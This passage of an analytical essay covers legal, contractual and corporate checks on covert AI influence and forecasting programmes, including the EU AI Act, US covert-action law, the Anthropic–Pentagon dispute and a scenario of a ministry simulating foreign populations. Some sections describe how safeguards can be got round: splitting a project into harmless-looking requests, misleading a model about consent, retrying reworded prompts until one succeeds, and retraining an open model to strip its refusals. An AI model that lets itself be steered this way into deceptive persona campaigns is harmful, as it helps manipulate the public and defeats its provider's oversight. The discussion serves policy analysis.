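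Legislators can respond by attaching conditions to an activity instead of a budget line. Section 3094 of title 50 of the US Code bars an intelligence agency from using any of its funds for an activity for which Congress has denied money. The rule applies however little the activity costs, but Congress has to know about the activity before it can deny money for it.

### European law

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, adding bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The bans most relevant to covert programmes have applied since February 2025, and the amendment left them unchanged, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to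 the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation if a case meets four conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
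4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An AI that runs persona accounts would probably meet the first condition, since it deceives people about who is speaking. The others are harder to prove. The persuasion experiments mostly measured stated opinions rather than decisions, and most of the effect faded. A campaign that frightened people away from the only available vaccine could plausibly cause significant harm, but one that slightly lowered trust in a parliament might not, even if it affected millions. The law firm Freshfields says the European Commission expects regulators to assess each case separately.

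Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, in which a system rates people or groups over time by their social behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that takes place in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm that it covers both public and private bodies. A system like the Xinjiang police platform would probably violate this rule. The rule would allow a forecast of unrest as long as nobody treated the people in the forecast worse because of it.

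Article 5(1)(d) bans assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a developer can add other evidence, such as a past conviction. The ban also covers only predictions that individuals will commit crimes, so it doesn't apply to forecasts that a district will riot or that a person will attend a lawful protest. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's political opinions. GoLaxy inferred them from accounts and posts, which are not biometric data.

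The Act's largest gap is Article 2(3), which exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from all of these bans. The exemption applies whatever type of organisation runs the system, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24 explains that a system sold for civilian use also falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and SORO might have described Camelot as such research.

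A government can't avoid the Act just by calling everything national security. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing, and that other laws may limit the Act's national security exclusion. A police force that forecasts riots would have a weaker claim to that exclusion than an intelligence agency. But outsiders would have to learn about the system before they could dispute its category.

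### American law

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets out the American rules on covert action. The president must find in writing that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must normally report it to the congressional intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit the report to eight leaders of Congress and anyone else the president chooses. Since 2014 the president has also had to prepare, for each type of activity, a written plan for responding if it is disclosed without authorization.

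Subsection (f) forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". This wording is narrower in some ways than the summary in the Belfer Center's *Covert Action*, which describes a ban on using intelligence agencies to influence domestic media and opinion. Subsection (e) defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad. Read literally, this excludes a purely domestic campaign, so other law would have to stop it, such as the Constitution or the limits Congress puts on spending for propaganda. The ban also applies only to intended influence, so an agency does not break it if persona accounts meant for Filipinos happen to reach Americans.

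Section 3093 applies whether people or machines do the work, but the exceptions in subsection (e) cover much of what an AI system would do. They include intelligence collection, which would cover most forecasting, and traditional military activities. In December 2019 Congress classified clandestine military operations in the information environment as traditional military activities. The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines began the next year. According to the Congressional Research Service, these definitions also determine which congressional committees oversee an operation.

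### A supplier able to refuse

Camelot depended on scholars, and Cambridge Analytica depended on data that Kogan had taken from Facebook. A sponsor that rents an AI model also depends on the model's provider, which can set rules, close accounts and train the model to decline some requests.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban election interference and political campaigning, and require the company's approval for national security or intelligence work. They also ban predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their traits or profile, in wording close to the AI Act's. Anthropic's public policy bans influence operations on behalf of states and tracking people without their consent. Neither company bans forecasting in general, and neither can tell from a question about why people revolt whether a student or an army is asking.

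The rules can also differ by customer. The Pentagon has had its own versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

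Anthropic could therefore not have witnessed a covert programme on Claude Gov, however well it detects misuse on its commercial service. Its two bans would not have prevented a new Camelot either, because Camelot studied foreigners. Congress had made a similar distinction between Americans and foreigners with Total Information Awareness.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI had changed what surveillance could do to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and that they would never have "veto power"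 over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that everyone accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and pointed out that the government had continued negotiating with the company immediately after calling it a danger.

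A federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on 25 September under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges voted 2–1 for the Pentagon. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin had attributed what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to a problem with the ordinary commercial model, and said Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

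On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

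If the September ruling stands, it will discourage suppliers from building refusals into the models they sell to the Pentagon. Those refusals could obstruct an agency even if it secretly ignored the limits in its contract. The judges treated that possibility as a legitimate reason to exclude the supplier.

The dispute also shows how little one refusal may achieve. The Pentagon had other vendors, and nobody has shown that it gave up any plan because Anthropic objected. If five companies could each do a job and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse about one time in three. In practice their decisions affect one another. Hegseth had instructed officials in January to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, and each vendor has seen what happened to Anthropic. If a model that anyone can download is good enough for the job, the work can go ahead even if every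 company refuses.

### Persuasion in the laboratories' safety frameworks

AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, listed persuasion among the risks it would measure. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could use to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's framework has concentrated on weapons and on AI that automates AI research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires companies that follow it to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

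These frameworks govern whether and how a company releases a model, so they could make a very persuasive model harder to obtain. They do much less about campaigns that need only ordinary persuasive ability. A threshold for the most advanced models would not cover the laptop-sized model that researchers trained to be more persuasive.

### The model as one of many hands

Anthropic has proposed that the model itself should act as a check. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. It argues that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials. If AI does their work, they can no longer prevent this by refusing. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. The document treats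 concealment as one sign of illegitimacy, which would apply to most covert steering.

Copies of one AI model are less independent of each other than human workers are. A sponsor who approaches 300 people will probably meet a few refusals, but if one copy of a model agrees to a request, the other 299 probably will too. However, a sponsor can replace one person who refuses, whereas a model that refused reliably would deprive the programme of its whole workforce.

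Models don't yet refuse that reliably. If a model declines a forbidden request 95% of the time and each rewording counts as an independent attempt, a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. An operator can also hide the purpose, as the Zurich researchers did when they told a model that Reddit users had consented. Even a refusal may not stop the operation, as in the campaign against Takaichi.

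People who refuse to take part are useful partly because they can tell others about a programme, as Galtung did. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should for now more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because the company doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that sees only part of a situation could easily accuse innocent people, but it means nobody learns of a refusal unless a person reads the log. The constitution also covers only general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

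### Whether companies should have a veto

Many people who dislike covert programmes may still not want a company to decide which ones a government can run. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president. Companies have commercial interests in what they refuse, and they may know little about the operation. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help a government it dislikes investigate an attack. The appeals court took seriously the Pentagon's fear that people might die if a model stopped following instructions during an operation. In April it had declined to suspend the exclusion, weighing the harm to "a single private company" against the interests of a military at war.

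Anthropic answered that it sought no control over military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing to sell something is far from a veto when the customer can buy it elsewhere. A refusal is much closer to a veto when only one company can do the job, or when a government already depends on a system and discovers its limits in an emergency.

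The argument from democracy is also weaker for covert programmes than for open ones. Voters can hold a government responsible only for what they know about, so a government that hides a programme from them cannot claim that they approved it. Secret briefings for legislators partly make up for this. But the phrase "all lawful uses" means little if the law has no rule on the use in question, and American law has few rules on forecasting foreigners' behaviour.

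In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the August ruling but complained that Congress had left Americans' privacy to the "whims of private companies". It wants statutory limits instead. Those are better in the long term because a statute applies to every supplier and to the government's own models, and voters can change it. Until legislators act, a company has a good case for refusing openly, in a contract the customer can reject, but a hidden limit that the customer discovers later is much harder to defend.

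### A modern Camelot, three ways

Suppose a defence ministry, like SORO, wants to estimate the risk of revolt in each district of five foreign countries and test which government measures would reduce it. It buys commercial data, collects public posts and creates 10,000 synthetic residents of each country. It keeps the project secret and does not yet plan to send anyone a message.

In the first version, the ministry rents a commercial model. The provider can see the requests, but a ministry that copied the Army's 1965 methods would split the work into small studies and leave out the overall goal. It would use one account to ask about food prices and another to simulate opinion surveys, and neither would look alarming. If the ministry bought a special government version on terms like those for Claude Gov, the provider would see nothing and the contract would probably allow the work.

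In the second version, the ministry uses a model it trained itself or downloaded. It can remove any refusals by retraining, and no provider receives its requests. It still needs computer chips and skilled staff, which a poorer or sanctioned state may struggle to get. The only other checks on the project are its own employees and whatever legislature and courts the country has. An American agency would have to report significant intelligence activities to the congressional intelligence committees, while a ministry in a one-party state might answer to nobody outside the leadership.

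In the third version, the ministry buys results from a company that sells simulated populations. The company operates openly and may have civilian customers who would leave after a scandal, as Cambridge Analytica's did. A firm that depends on defence contracts is less vulnerable to that loss. If the company rents its model from another provider, that provider sees the company's requests but may not know that the ministry is the customer.

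| Constraint | Commercial model | State's own model | Company selling simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting insider | May bind, if an analyst knows the whole purpose | Weak, if staff are few, vetted and subject to secrecy laws | May bind, if employees know who the customer is |
| Local cooperation | Weak, if purchased data and posts are recent enough | Weak, if the state can also intercept communications | Weak, if brokers sell data without asking its purpose |
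| Host government | Weak, if the country is a small market for the provider | Does not bind, if it has no leverage over the sponsoring state | May bind, if the company has customers or assets there |
| Legislature's control of money | Weak, if a general AI contract covers the cost | May bind, if the legislature is independent and learns the purpose | Weak, if the purchase is a small part of a larger contract |
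| Law on the conduct | Weak, if the sponsor's law allows intelligence work abroad | Weak, on the same assumption | Binds some civilian work in the EU; weak if the only use is national security |
| Supplier's refusal | May bind, if the provider sees the requests and recognises the project | Does not bind, if the ministry already has the model and the chips | May bind, if the company or its model provider will give up the sale |

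Several entries would change if the ministry used its forecasts to run persona accounts. The platforms carrying the messages could detect and remove them, and the host government could collect them as evidence. An American intelligence agency would need a presidential finding, though the military might be able to avoid that requirement by calling the campaign a traditional military activity. None of this applies while the ministry only makes forecasts, as SORO planned to do.
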